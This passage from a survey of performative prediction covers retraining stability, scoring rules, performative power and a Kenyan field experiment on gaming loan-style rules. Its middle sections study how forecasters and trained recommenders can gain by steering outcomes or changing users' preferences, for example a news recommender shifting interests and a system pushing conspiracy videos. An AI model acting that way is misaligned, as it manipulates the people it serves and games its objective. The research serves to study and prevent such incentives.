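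### Stability without conditions on people

When responses are stronger, a single stable model may not exist, as with the festival. Even where one exists, finding it belongs to a class of problems with no known efficient general method. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid both difficulties by letting the learner choose at random among all the models it has used so far. They call this mixture stable if no single model would have a lower average loss on the data the mixture produces.

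They prove that every learning method with vanishing regret leads to a stable mixture, however people respond. Regret is again the learner's total shortfall, here against the best single model on the same recorded cases. It vanishes if the shortfall per round shrinks to zero as the number of rounds, T, grows. Each recorded case is a random draw from the data that the model then in use produced, so over many rounds the record becomes a fair sample of the mixture's data. When regret is low, no single model would have done much better on the record, so none would do much better on the mixture's data either. For gradient descent on convex losses, the best single model's remaining advantage shrinks roughly as 1/√T.

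Retraining has vanishing regret if the loss is strongly convex and the developer trains on the whole history instead of the latest round. On the road where each predicted car deters one and a half, the predictions then go from 42 to 37, 40.75 and 40.1, whereas training on only the latest round would make them swing ever wider. For the festival, the predictions approach ½, and half of the season's evenings are full. That forecast is right only on average, because each evening is either full or empty.

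The result also covers several companies whose models affect the same people, such as competing navigation services, provided that each uses a method with vanishing regret. Earlier guarantees for this case had conditions that became harder to meet as the number of companies grew. Farina and Perdomo think their theorem explains why common learning methods don't produce runaway feedback loops. The theorem does not bring a learner any closer to the optimum, because it evaluates every alternative model on data that other models produced.

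### Looking for the optimum

A developer can check that a model is stable by deploying it, retraining on the resulting data and seeing whether the same model comes back. Checking that it is optimal requires knowing what data every other model would have produced. Improving the model step by step may also fail to reach the optimum. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues show that even when retraining is certain to converge, the performative risk can be shaped like a hill. The best model is then at one end of the range, and small improvements may lead to the opposite end.

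Kehrenberg and colleagues sort methods by how much the developer must know about the distribution map. Retraining needs only data sampled after each deployment, but it may take many rounds, and each round requires a real deployment unless the developer has a good simulator. Methods that seek the optimum need either a plan for trying different models or a mathematical model of how people respond.

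The test example shows why data from a single deployment are not enough to find the best model. At θ = 0.133, the school sees 63.3 per cent of its strong pupils pass, exactly as predicted. This would happen if μ were 0.1 and ε were 0.25, in which case the optimum is 0.2, but also if μ were 0.133 and ε were 0, in which case predictions have no effect and the school already has the best model.

A second deployment can distinguish the two cases if the effect is linear, as the school assumes. If strong pupils pass 60 per cent of the time at θ = 0 and 62.5 per cent at θ = 0.1, then ε is 0.025/0.1 = 0.25. But the school would need about 3,000 pupils under each model for this difference to be twice its standard error. With θ = 0.4 instead of 0.1, about 180 under each would be enough, but the school would be predicting a 90 per cent pass rate for pupils who pass 70 per cent of the time.

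One method in the survey, by Lin and Zrnic, does this more generally. The developer deploys a variety of models, fits a formula for the response and finds the best model according to the formula. More data reduce random error but don't help if the formula has the wrong form.

A method by Jagadeesan and colleagues requires only a limit on the sensitivity, not a formula. After deploying one model, the developer can calculate how any other model would have done on the same cases. The other model's performative risk differs from this figure by at most an amount proportional to the distance between the two models, so the developer can rule out many models without deploying them.

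The problem is simpler if each prediction affects only the outcome of the person it concerns, as when a school gives extra help to pupils it expects to drop out. The developer must learn how likely each outcome is for a given kind of person and a given prediction, and can then choose for each person the prediction with the lowest expected loss. But learning these probabilities requires similar people to have received different predictions, and a single model usually gives them the same one.

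### Slow responses and outside drift

The distribution map describes people's behaviour after they have finished responding, however long that takes. Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest that traffic may settle within hours of a change in route recommendations, but borrowers may take years to learn how a lending model works. They know of no solution for a developer who has to wait for such a slow response after every deployment.

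In some later theory, the data depend on the past as well as on the current model. In one version, a fixed share of the population responds to the new model in each period and the rest of the distribution stays as it was. Suppose this share is a fifth a month and the school moves from θ = 0 to θ = 0.1. The pass rate of strong pupils will eventually rise from 60 to 62.5 per cent, but after one month it will be only 60.5 per cent. If the school measured the effect then, it would estimate ε at 0.05 instead of 0.25. Nine-tenths of the effect would take 11 months to appear.

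Farina and Perdomo's theorem still holds when the data depend on the whole history of models, because the proof doesn't require people to respond immediately.

Delay also makes it harder to distinguish the model's own effect from drift that would have happened anyway. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues suspect that developers often mistake the model's effect for outside drift. They went through a published table of applications with drifting data and picked out those where the model is a plausible cause, including fraud detection, crime prediction and product recommendations. They judged this from how such systems work and did not measure how much of the drift the models had caused.

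Their framework assumes that the same model always produces the same distribution, so the school could test whether its new model caused the change in pass rates by going back to the old one and waiting for responses to settle. The old pass rates would return if the new model had caused the change, but not if something else had.

Using different models at the same time in comparable schools is faster. Suppose the pass rate of strong pupils rises from 60 to 61 per cent in schools with θ = 0, and to 63.5 per cent in schools with θ = 0.1. The one-point rise common to both groups must have another cause, and the remaining 2.5 points in the second group come from the model. This comparison fails if teachers in one school react to the model used in another.

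The retraining record is weaker evidence. In the test example, each update changes θ by a quarter as much as the one before, whereas a steady outside trend would eventually change θ by about the same amount each time.

### Stable but bad

A stable model may be bad, and the data it produces give the developer no reason to replace it. Suppose a forecaster gives each of a hundred similar banks a 95 per cent chance of failing, depositors run, and 95 of the banks fail. Retraining on this record gives 95 per cent again, and nothing in the record shows that 98 of the banks would have survived if the forecast had been 2 per cent. Farina and Perdomo cite worst-case examples in which the stable solution has the highest performative risk.

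When predictions have little influence, the bound of 2Lε/γ guarantees that stable models are close to the optimum. This supports retraining in many ordinary systems, but it depends on knowing that ε is small, which data from a single model can't establish. The bound also doesn't help the bank forecaster, whose predictions have a great deal of influence.

The developer could instead deploy other models from time to time to find out whether they do better. But somebody has to receive the worse predictions during the trial, and Kehrenberg and colleagues note that collecting data in this way can be very expensive or even unethical. A school can probably justify giving slightly different predictions for a term, but a forecaster can hardly justify announcing that a sound bank is about to fail in order to observe how depositors react.

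A third reply is that accuracy is the wrong aim. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that an efficient method can always find accurate predictions of social events, however the predictions influence the data. It also shows that such predictions are often undesirable.

Minimising performative risk does not solve this problem. With squared loss, the forecast of 95 per cent has a risk of 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, and the calm forecast of 2 per cent has a lower risk of about 0.02. But if the calm forecast were 10 per cent, its risk would be 0.09, and the forecast that ruins 95 banks would have the lower risk. To avoid this, the developer has to count bank failures as a loss, as well as prediction errors.

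## Theory of predictors that gain by moving the outcome

A forecaster whose pay depends on accuracy can earn more by understanding an event better. If the forecast also affects the event, as it did for the banks, she can earn more by making the event easier to predict. A program trained to reduce its errors can also do so by making events easier to predict, if the training reflects the program's own effect on events.

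### Rewards for honesty

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a reward or a penalty. It is proper if a forecaster who can't affect the outcome expects to do best by reporting the chance she believes in, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. The squared penalty is strictly proper. If an event has a chance q and she reports p, her penalty is (1 − p)² when it happens and p² when it doesn't, which averages

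q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

She can't change the q(1 − q), which comes from chance, so she does best by reporting p = q.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that this guarantee fails once q depends on p. Suppose a confident forecast attracts customers, so that the chance of a new product selling out is q = 0.2 + 0.6p. The expected penalty is then 0.2 + 0.2p − 0.2p².

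| Forecast | Chance of selling out | Penalty from chance | Penalty from misreporting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 25% | 35% | 0.2275 | 0.01 | 0.2375 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 75% | 65% | 0.2275 | 0.01 | 0.2375 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

The only self-confirming forecast, 50 per cent, has the highest penalty. Announcing that a sell-out is certain lowers the penalty to 0.20, even though the product then sells out only 80 per cent of the time. Announcing that it won't sell out gives the same penalty. The forecaster therefore gains by making the result more predictable, whether or not the product succeeds.

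More generally, suppose each one-point change in the forecast moves the chance of the outcome by α points. If α is below ½ and the best forecast isn't 0 or 100 per cent, the gap between that forecast and the true chance is α times the forecast's distance from 50 per cent. For the school, α is 0.25 and the optimal model predicted 70 per cent, which is 20 points from 50. The gap is therefore 5 points, and the pupils pass 65 per cent of the time. If α is above ½, as it is for the product, the best forecast is always 0 or 100 per cent.

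Other scoring rules have the same weakness. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper rule, there are cases where only one forecast is self-confirming and some other forecast scores better. They also simulated forecasts over five outcomes with about 950 randomly drawn linear responses. On average, the straight-line distance between the best-scoring forecast and the probabilities it led to was 0.10, equivalent to moving about 7 percentage points from one outcome to another. Real responses may be weaker than random ones, so this figure doesn't estimate any actual forecaster's error.

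### Changing the reward

For two outcomes, a different scoring rule can make the error as small as the client likes. An honest forecaster's expected reward is a convex function of the event's chance, p. The slope of this curve measures what she gains by moving the chance, and its curvature measures what she loses by misreporting, so the client needs a curve whose slope is small compared with its curvature. For the exponential curve e^(Kp), the ratio of slope to curvature is 1/K everywhere, so a larger K gives a smaller error. With K = 60, her best forecast for the product is 52.5 per cent, and it sells out 51.5 per cent of the time.

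But a misreport of a given size now costs the forecaster e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times as much when the true chance is two-thirds as when it is one half, so a client who puts €1 at stake at one half has to put about €22,000 at stake at two-thirds. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any rule this accurate has stakes that vary exponentially. They also prove that with three or more outcomes, no proper rule can guarantee an arbitrarily small error if the client knows only a limit on the forecaster's influence. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) constructs a simple class of rules that deters manipulation, but again only for two outcomes, and under particular assumptions about influence and audits.

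When several forecasts would each be accurate if published, honesty doesn't determine which one to publish. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's forecast of a bank run would be accurate if it gave a probability of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. The exponential scoring rule gives higher scores at high probabilities, so it favours 90. Retraining removes this preference because it treats the last outcome as fixed. Forecasts then settle at 10 per cent if they start below 60 and at 90 if they start above it, so the depositors' savings depend on where the forecasts happened to start.

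### Removing the influence

A forecast that nobody sees can't change the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues note that most earlier work on AI systems that only answer questions used this fact, by having the system predict a world that it cannot influence. For instance, a developer could keep a random share of the forecasts secret and reward the system only for those. Suppose the product would sell out 30 per cent of the time if nobody read a forecast. The system then honestly reports 30 per cent, which is correct only if nobody reads it, because the chance rises to 38 per cent once customers do.

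*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) makes the forecast conditional on how people respond. Suppose officials respond to a forecast of many Covid cases with social distancing that prevents them, and respond to a forecast of few cases by doing nothing, so that cases rise. Neither forecast comes true, but the forecaster can correctly predict many cases without distancing and few with it. This works when the forecast affects cases only through the officials' decision and nothing else affects both the decision and the cases.

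A correct forecast then exists, but ordinary scoring rules still don't ensure that the forecaster reports it. Suppose a surge is certain without distancing and 40 per cent likely with it, and officials choose the option with the lower forecast. If the forecaster is honest, officials impose distancing and the forecaster's expected penalty is 0.24. If the forecaster claims 99 per cent without distancing and 100 per cent with it, officials do nothing, the surge comes and the penalty is 0.0001. Nobody tests the false claim about distancing. Officials could test it by sometimes choosing at random, but they would then sometimes choose the option they believe is worse.

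Boeken and colleagues prove a general impossibility result for ordinary scoring rules and offer two ways round it. The client can pay the forecaster partly according to how well the decision turns out, so that a needless surge also costs her money. This requires measuring what the officials are trying to achieve. Alternatively, the client can score her on an estimate of the squared gap between the forecast p and the chance q, which leaves out the part of the penalty that steering reduces. With two independent outcomes y₁ and y₂ under the same forecast, each 1 or 0, one such estimate is (p − y₁)(p − y₂), which averages (p − q)². The penalty would then be 0.04 for certainty about the product and zero for the self-confirming forecast. Getting two outcomes is difficult, since an election, for example, happens only once.

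### Learning, steering and power

Forecasters are not the only ones who can gain in this way. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, split the performative risk of a new model θ into two parts, with φ as the model now in use:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

A firm learns when it lowers the first term by fitting the existing data, and steers when it lowers the term in brackets by changing the data. If the current forecast for the product is 50 per cent, a forecast of 100 per cent has a risk of 0.50 on current data, twice that of the current forecast, so a firm that only learns would reject it. But deploying it changes the data and reduces its risk by 0.30, to 0.20, so a firm that also counts the gain from steering would prefer it.

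How much a firm can gain by steering depends on how far it can move people. Hardt and colleagues measure this as performative power:

P = max over f in F of the average over people u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

F is the set of changes the firm could make, z(u) is a person's present data, and z_f(u) is what the data would be after change f. The investigator chooses how to measure distance, for example in minutes of viewing or points on a credit score.

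Suppose the bank has no cutoff yet for the loan applicants whose true scores are spread evenly from 500 to 700 and who will fake up to 50 points. Any single cutoff from 550 to 700 makes a quarter of them add 25 points on average, so the bank's power is 6.25 points per applicant. If the bank could set each applicant's cutoff 50 points above their true score, everyone would add 50 points. Hardt and colleagues prove that full personalisation maximises a firm's power in this kind of model. Outside options reduce that power. If applicants can get a loan worth €30 elsewhere without faking anything, the bank's €50 loan is worth only €20 more to them, and nobody will fake more than 20 points.

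They also prove that two firms with interchangeable services have no power in equilibrium if neither will adopt a rule that loses money. The proof assumes that people compare the two firms and switch freely, which may not be true of platforms that hold a user's contacts or purchase history. When many firms share a population evenly, each acts almost as if the data were fixed, and the market approaches a performatively stable model. If the firms collude, they can steer the population as a monopoly would.

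A firm that trains on existing data comes within 4LP of the lowest performative risk, where L is the most that the loss can change when the data move by one unit. When the firm's power P is low, it therefore has little to gain from steering. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that a platform may have high power without using it. An investigator can establish a lower bound on power by measuring the effect of any one change, such as a reordering of search results, without defining the market or knowing what the firm wants.

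### When training favours changing the users

A recommender can predict clicks better by learning what its users like, or by changing them so that their clicks are easier to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, distinguish whether an incentive to make such a change is present, revealed or pursued. It is present if the change would improve performance. It is revealed if, given enough capacity and training, the training method would teach the system to make the change. It is pursued if the system does make the change. The calculation for the product shows only that an incentive is present. A program fitted to stored records may never exploit it, because the outcomes in those records are already fixed.

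Krueger and colleagues built a small test to see which training methods reveal the incentive. A program repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average 0, so the best honest prediction is 0 for each. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other number will be exactly 0 in the next round. If both numbers have a variance of 1, predicting just over 0.5 raises the expected squared error by just over 0.25 in the current round and lowers it by 1 in the next.

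Ordinary gradient descent, which adjusts the program to reduce its current error, almost never produced a program that made its own next round easier. Population-based training, with the same loss function and task, often did when the population was large. This method trains many copies of the program at once and at intervals replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Every copy still learns only from its current error, but one that has made its own next round easier scores better when the copies are compared, so it gets copied.

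Making a learner short-sighted doesn't reliably prevent this. In another test, a program meant to maximise only its current reward played a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always gave a higher immediate reward, while cooperating increased only the next round's reward. With Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, the program still cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs, without any selection among copies. The program rarely changed its move, so cooperation mostly followed cooperation, and its estimate of the present move's value included the benefit of the previous one.

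In Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service, showing users an article increased their interest in similar ones, and users came back more often if the top article interested them. Population-based training raised accuracy faster than ordinary training and changed users' interests more. Among recommenders that were right more than 60 per cent of the time, it also changed interests more at the same accuracy, so better prediction alone doesn't explain the difference. Users' interests changed under ordinary training too, because the simulation changes them whenever an article is shown. A shift in a real platform's users is therefore weak evidence that its system pursues that shift. The comparison between training methods in the simulation is stronger evidence.

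They also rotated the programs among copies of the environment, so that the benefits of each program's influence went to another program. This reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the ordinary level in most versions of the small tests, but it did not work well in the news simulation.

### Goals that a system can change

A system that learns what people want and tries to satisfy them can also change what they want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy videos but would want them if he became a conspiracy theorist. The first video scores −100 by his present standards, and each later one scores +100 by his new standards. If showing nothing scores 0, a system that adds up his reactions breaks even after two videos and gains from the third onwards.

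They say an objective creates an incentive to influence if every best strategy for it makes the person's goals develop differently than they would if the system did nothing. A system that plans only two steps ahead has no such incentive with Bob. But only a system that looks further ahead has a reason to avoid clickbait, which earns a click at once and loses trust later. No single planning horizon removes both problems.

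Carroll and colleagues then compare eight objectives, and each fails in at least one example.

| Whose judgement the system tries to satisfy | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | It pays to make the person easier to please |
| The person's at the end | Earlier objections to being changed count for nothing |
| The person's at the start | The person can't outgrow old goals |
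| The person's as it would have developed without the system | The system can't help anyone develop better goals |
| The person's at each moment, with no influence allowed | There may be little that the system can do |
| The person's immediate reaction | Clickbait still pays |
| That of one version of the person, chosen by the designer | The designer may choose badly |
| That of every possible version, none of them worse off than without the system | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

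Sticking to a person's original goals can even go against what they later want. For example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there after he wanted to leave.

These examples are deliberately simple, and they assume that the designer knows all of a person's possible goals and how they change. They show that each objective can fail, but not how often. Carroll and colleagues regard clickbait and flattering chatbots as consistent with their theory, but both could also arise without any change in what people want, since users may already like lurid headlines and compliments. Experiments that train language models on user ratings can distinguish these explanations only if they also measure whether the users' goals have changed.

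## Experiments with people

In the loan example, the bank knew that a faked point costs an applicant €1, and applicants responded exactly as the theory predicts. A real lender doesn't know how hard each feature is to change or whether applicants will bother to change it. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, measured both in a field experiment with 1,557 smartphone owners in Kenya. They then tested whether rules based on these measurements still work when people know the rules. They knew of no earlier study that had tested such rules on people who could earn money by gaming them.

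### An app that pays for predictions

Many Kenyans borrow small sums through apps that decide whom to lend to based on how applicants use their phones. In 2018, 27 per cent of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding. Borrowers have a reason to find out which phone habits get a loan approved. Bloomberg reported in 2015 that a fraudster had spent several months using 30 SIM cards to study one lender's approvals, then had taken $30,000 in a day and vanished.

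Financial regulations kept Björkegren and colleagues from making loans, so they paid people to use their phones like a certain kind of person. With the Busara Center, a research organisation in Nairobi, they built an app that recorded calls, texts, app use, battery charge and location, and turned the records into more than 1,000 features. When participants joined, they answered questions about their income, family and work and took a short test of non-verbal reasoning. The outcomes that the app later had to predict came from these answers and some records from the first week of phone use. Later phone use could not change those outcomes, so any change participants made for the money was gaming.

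The study had three phases and ended in January 2020. In phase 0, participants joined in groups of about 200 a week and used their phones as usual for a week in return for a flat payment. In phase 1, the app offered most of them money each week for one particular behaviour, while about a third again received a flat payment. These two phases overlapped and took 19 weeks. In phase 2, which lasted eight weeks, the payment depended on a prediction.

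A phase 1 offer might pay 3 shillings for each text sent after six in the evening, up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) a week. Other offers deducted money. For example, a participant might start with 100 shillings and lose 3 for each call she received in working hours. A random draw decided which behaviour each person's offer covered and the rate, because people who text a lot may differ in many other ways from people who text little. With random rates, if people offered a high rate send more texts than people offered a low one, the payment must be the cause. Participants had to accept each week's challenge before the app showed it to them, so they couldn't turn down only the unattractive ones.

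### How far people move

Suppose that a participant would naturally send x̄ texts a week, that each text earns her β, and that moving away from her natural level takes more and more effort the further she goes. Björkegren and colleagues assume that this cost is quadratic, so she chooses the number of texts x that maximises

βx − ½c(x − x̄)²

where c measures how hard the behaviour is to change. One more text brings her β and adds c(x − x̄) to her cost. She stops where the two are equal, which is at

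x\* = x̄ + β/c

Her behaviour therefore shifts by the rule's weight divided by the cost. At a weight of 2, it shifts by 4 if the cost is 0.5 and by 0.1 if the cost is 20. With several behaviours, β becomes a list of weights, c becomes a table of costs, C, and the response is x\* = x̄ + C⁻¹β. The table also has entries for pairs of behaviours, since sending more texts may make it easier to receive more.

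An applicant who faces a cutoff either changes enough to reach it or doesn't change at all. Here everyone changes their behaviour a little, because each extra text earns money. The formula also implies that doubling the payment doubles the change. Across almost 180,000 weekly records of single behaviours, responses rose roughly linearly with the payment. People seemed to respond less to deductions than to rewards, but few of the offers involved deductions.

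The table shows some of the estimated costs, with the response that the formula gives when each action earns one US cent.

| Behaviour | Estimated cost c | Extra actions a week |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a text | 0.035 | 29 |
| Receiving a text | 0.037 | 27 |
| Making a call | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Receiving a call | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Receiving texts from one more person | 6.04 | 0.2 |

The order makes sense because texts cost less than calls, and a participant can make a call whenever she likes but needs someone else to call her to receive one. The individual figures are less certain. A direct comparison of paid and unpaid weeks gives about 25 extra texts for each cent, with a standard error of 16. The evidence that payments changed behaviour is strong only when all the behaviours are considered together.

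The highest cost estimates run into the billions, including 184 billion for spending a larger share of the week near the research centre. The estimation method raises every cost unless the data show a response, so such a figure probably means only that nobody visibly responded.

Björkegren and colleagues also tested whether paying people for one behaviour changed their other behaviours. Participants paid for missed incoming calls sent more texts, perhaps to ask their friends to ring. But only about 5 per cent of these cross-effects were statistically significant, which is what chance would produce, so the researchers set them all to zero.

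People differed in how easily they changed their habits. Those who described their technical skills as advanced found it about 9 per cent easier than others did, but most of the variation could not be explained by observed traits like this. Someone at the 90th percentile of ability to change habits found a given change about half as hard as someone at the 10th.

### Turning costs into a rule

Gaming reduces accuracy here only because people respond unevenly. If everyone had the same costs, each person's feature would rise by β/c and each prediction by β²/c, and the developer could subtract that amount from every prediction. Let γ be a person's ease of gaming, with an average of 1, so that her feature rises by γβ/c and her prediction by γβ²/c. With β = 2 and c = 0.5, the prediction rises by 4 for someone with γ = ½ and by 12 for someone with γ = 1½, so no single correction works for both.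 With c = 20, the predictions rise by only 0.1 and 0.3, and the difference hardly matters.

Ordinary least squares chooses the weights that minimise the average of (y − α − βx̄)², where α is a constant that the developer also fits. The strategy-robust rule instead minimises the average of

(y − α − β(x̄ + γβ/c))²

so it is the best fit to the behaviour that it will itself bring about. The developer doesn't know each person's γ and averages over a range of plausible values.

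Regularisation is a standard way to keep weights small. LASSO, the version Björkegren and colleagues used for comparison, adds a penalty of λΣ|β| to the average error. This guards against fitting chance patterns in the sample, but the penalty depends on the size of each weight, not on how easily people can change the corresponding feature.

For example, suppose an outcome equals twice the sum of two features, which are independent and each have a variance of 1 when nobody games them. Changing the first feature costs 0.5 and changing the second costs 20. Half the people have γ = ½ and half have γ = 1½, regardless of their outcome. Because the two features are equally predictive, LASSO shrinks their weights equally.

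| Rule | Weight on the cheap feature | Weight on the costly feature | Average squared error after people respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 2 | 2 | 16.8 |
| LASSO with the best possible penalty | 0.99 | 0.99 | 3.0 |
| Strategy-robust | 0.81 | 1.93 | 2.0 |

The robust rule reduces the weight on the feature that is easy to manipulate and barely changes the other weight. LASSO can halve the weight on the easily manipulated feature only by also halving the weight on the reliable one. In practice it would do much worse than the table suggests, because developers choose the penalty that predicts best on data collected before anyone has a reason to game the rule, and in this example that penalty is zero. If the easily manipulated feature were slightly more predictive than the reliable one, a large penalty would remove the reliable one first.

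The robust method may increase the weight on a feature that people can game, rather than reduce it, if the people who find gaming easy also tend to have high values of the outcome. A heavily gamed feature then helps predict the outcome. For example, if a lender wants technically skilled borrowers, an applicant's ability to game its app could be evidence of that skill.

### Hidden and disclosed rules

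In one week of phase 2, the app might offer a participant up to 1,000 shillings if it predicted that they were a high earner. Targets in other weeks included intelligence, marital status, technical skill and number of friends. For each target, the experiment randomized whether the payment followed a LASSO rule or a strategy-robust one, and whether the participant saw the rule. Participants who saw the rule got the formula in everyday words and sliders for calculating their pay. Focus groups had struggled with decimals, so the app expressed a weight of 0.3 as 3 shillings for every 10 texts. No rule used more than three features.

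The ordinary rule for income paid 301 cents, plus 0.625 for each call made, minus 0.395 for each text sent, plus 0.065 for each text received. The robust rule kept most of the weight on calls, at 0.542, and reduced the deduction for each text sent to 0.107. It replaced the payment for texts received with a deduction of 0.121 for each evening text. By the response formula, the ordinary rule's deduction for texts sent would lead a typical participant to send 11 fewer a week (0.395/0.035), and the robust rule's deduction would lead them to send 3 fewer.

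Together, the shifts under the ordinary rule would add only about 5 cents to a typical payment of more than $3. The model still predicted a visible loss of accuracy, nearly all of which must come from uneven responses.

Participants who saw the income rule sent 17.5 fewer texts and made 13.7 more calls a week than in their unpaid weeks. Both changes are in the direction the rule rewards, but the standard errors are 11.0 and 12.9, so neither is convincing by itself. The pattern is clearer across all targets, where 75 per cent of the estimated changes went in the rewarded direction when participants could see the rule, compared with only 39 per cent when they couldn't. Those who had to guess may have been wrong about how, for instance, a high earner uses a phone.

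The next table gives the errors averaged over all targets. Each error is the root-mean-square difference between what participants received and what they should have received given their true characteristics.

| | Ordinary rule (LASSO) | Strategy-robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Expected if nobody responds | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Model's prediction for a disclosed rule | $7.78 | $4.02 |
| Measured, rule hidden | $3.78 | $3.71 |
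| Measured, rule disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the ordinary rule raised its error from $3.78 to $4.64, an increase of 23 per cent. If an organisation disclosed its rule and switched to a robust one at the same time, its error would rise from $3.78 to $4.13, or 9.3 per cent. The October 2025 draft of the study gives standard errors of 5.9 and 4.2 percentage points for these two increases, and the online appendix of August 2026 reports the same measured errors. The 95 per cent confidence intervals are about 11 to 34 per cent for the ordinary rule and 1 to 18 per cent for the robust one. Although these intervals overlap, the robust rule's error was $0.51 lower when the two disclosed rules were compared directly, a difference that chance would produce about one time in fifty (p = 0.021).

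The estimated loss from disclosure depends on the baseline and the error measure. The 9.3 per cent figure compares the disclosed robust rule with the hidden ordinary one, which suits an organisation deciding whether to adopt the robust rule and disclose it at the same time. The loss is 11 per cent relative to the hidden robust rule. The researchers had planned to report squared errors, which most of the theory uses, but switched to their square root because it is in dollars. In squared errors, the loss from disclosure is 51 per cent for the ordinary rule and 19 per cent for the robust rule.

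In theory, secrecy can help or harm a learner, and in this experiment it helped under both kinds of rule. Even when hidden, the robust rule did slightly better than the ordinary one, by 7 cents, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

### How much weight the result can bear

The evidence that the robust rules do better comes from the average over many targets. For income alone, the disclosed robust rule had an error of $3.48, compared with $3.68 for the comparison rule. Each rule had fewer than a hundred weekly records, and a gap of that size often arises by chance (p = 0.495).

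The choice of targets may also make the method look more effective than it usually would be. Before phase 2, Björkegren and colleagues kept only targets for which the ordinary and robust rules differed enough to be worth comparing. They added this criterion after registering their plan in the AEA RCT Registry, a public record of economics trials. The criterion made sensible use of a limited budget, but it favours targets where gaming does the most damage, as they acknowledge in the appendix. For a target chosen at random, both the loss from disclosing the rule and the gain from using a robust one would probably be smaller.

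Some participants may have had practice, because they had earned money in phase 1 for the same behaviours that a phase 2 rule rewarded. Excluding them hardly changes the comparison of the disclosed rules, with errors of $4.68 under the ordinary rule and $4.11 under the robust one. But the remaining participants' results don't confirm that disclosure increases error, because their error under the hidden ordinary rule was $5.12 (standard error $0.45), higher than under the disclosed one.

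The estimates have also changed with the analysis. *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, an earlier version of the study, first circulated in 2018 and revised in July 2023, put the losses from disclosure at 17 per cent for the ordinary rule and 6 per cent for the other. In all versions, the ordinary rule loses two to three times as much from disclosure, which is a safer conclusion than any exact percentage.

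The rules predicted poorly even without manipulation. Phone use explained less than 3 per cent of the variation in income or intelligence. The intelligence rule was meant to pay $10 to people with an above-median test score and nothing to the rest, so paying everyone $5 would have given an error of about $5.00. Under the model, the ordinary rule would have had an error of $4.97 if nobody changed their phone use in response. A lender whose data predict repayment well could lose more accuracy when people game its strongest features, but it also has more good features to use instead. We can't tell from the Kenyan data which of these would matter more.

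The stakes were small, with a limit of about $10 a week and average payments under $4. This is close to the size of a typical phone loan in Kenya at the time, which averaged $4.80, but far below the stakes of a mortgage or a job. Each offer lasted a week, so nobody had time to study a rule for months or build a business selling tricks, as the fraudster with the 30 SIM cards might have done. Higher stakes and more time would probably increase gaming and might reveal ways of gaming that are easy once someone has found them. The costs from phase 1 would then be out of date.

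All the rules were simple sums of up to three features, so a participant could work out what another ten texts would earn her. With a model that combines hundreds of features, people may learn little about what to do even from full disclosure. The formula β/c also no longer applies as it stands, because the reward for one behaviour then depends on the others.

### Measuring costs, or doing without

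A robust rule needs cost estimates before it can be used, and in Kenya these took 19 weeks of paid experiments. The estimates did not have to be exact. The model predicted an error of $7.78 for the disclosed ordinary rules, far above the actual $4.64, but its predictions for the robust rules were close. Björkegren and colleagues conclude that the method works mainly by avoiding rules that invite heavy gaming, without having to predict precisely how badly those rules would perform. The researchers had no time to check their calculations between phases and later found two errors in the rules they had used. According to their corrected model, the median rule still achieved 90 per cent of the possible improvement.

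The developer has to decide how unevenly people will respond, and the phase 1 data alone were not enough to settle this. When the model assumed that responses varied only through the small effect of technical skill, it predicted the accuracy of disclosed rules no better than a model in which nobody games. The researchers chose a value by simulation, checked it against the first weeks of phase 2, and kept it in all but one week. A company would similarly need to disclose some rules on a trial basis to check its setting.

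As a much cheaper alternative to paying people to change their behaviour, the researchers asked 158 online workers and 13 specialists to predict how much a typical Kenyan would change each behaviour for a given payment. One respondent pointed out that if a call earned more than it cost, two friends could leave the line open all day. But as a group, the respondents saw little difference between behaviours. For seven behaviours used in the rules for income and intelligence, their answers implied costs between 3.8 and 5.9, whereas the experiment's estimates ranged from 0.035 to 3.5.

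In simulations of a disclosed income rule, basing the rule on these answers still achieved about four-fifths of the improvement that came from basing it on the measured costs, but there was no improvement for intelligence.

Another simple option is to drop the features that look easy to game, but this sometimes leaves none that predict the outcome. Some of the most predictive features in the experiment, such as average battery level, were also among the easier ones to change. The robust method can still get some information from them.

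The most common approach in industry is to keep the rule secret and retrain it when it stops working. Björkegren and colleagues simulated retraining using the responses they had measured. After about four rounds, the retrained rule did nearly as well as the robust rule, but then it got worse, slightly for income and more seriously for intelligence, where its error eventually exceeded the first rule's. The theory of performative prediction allows for such failures. However, the participants in these rounds were simulated, and nobody retrained a disclosed rule on the real ones.

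### Listeners who know how a recommender learns

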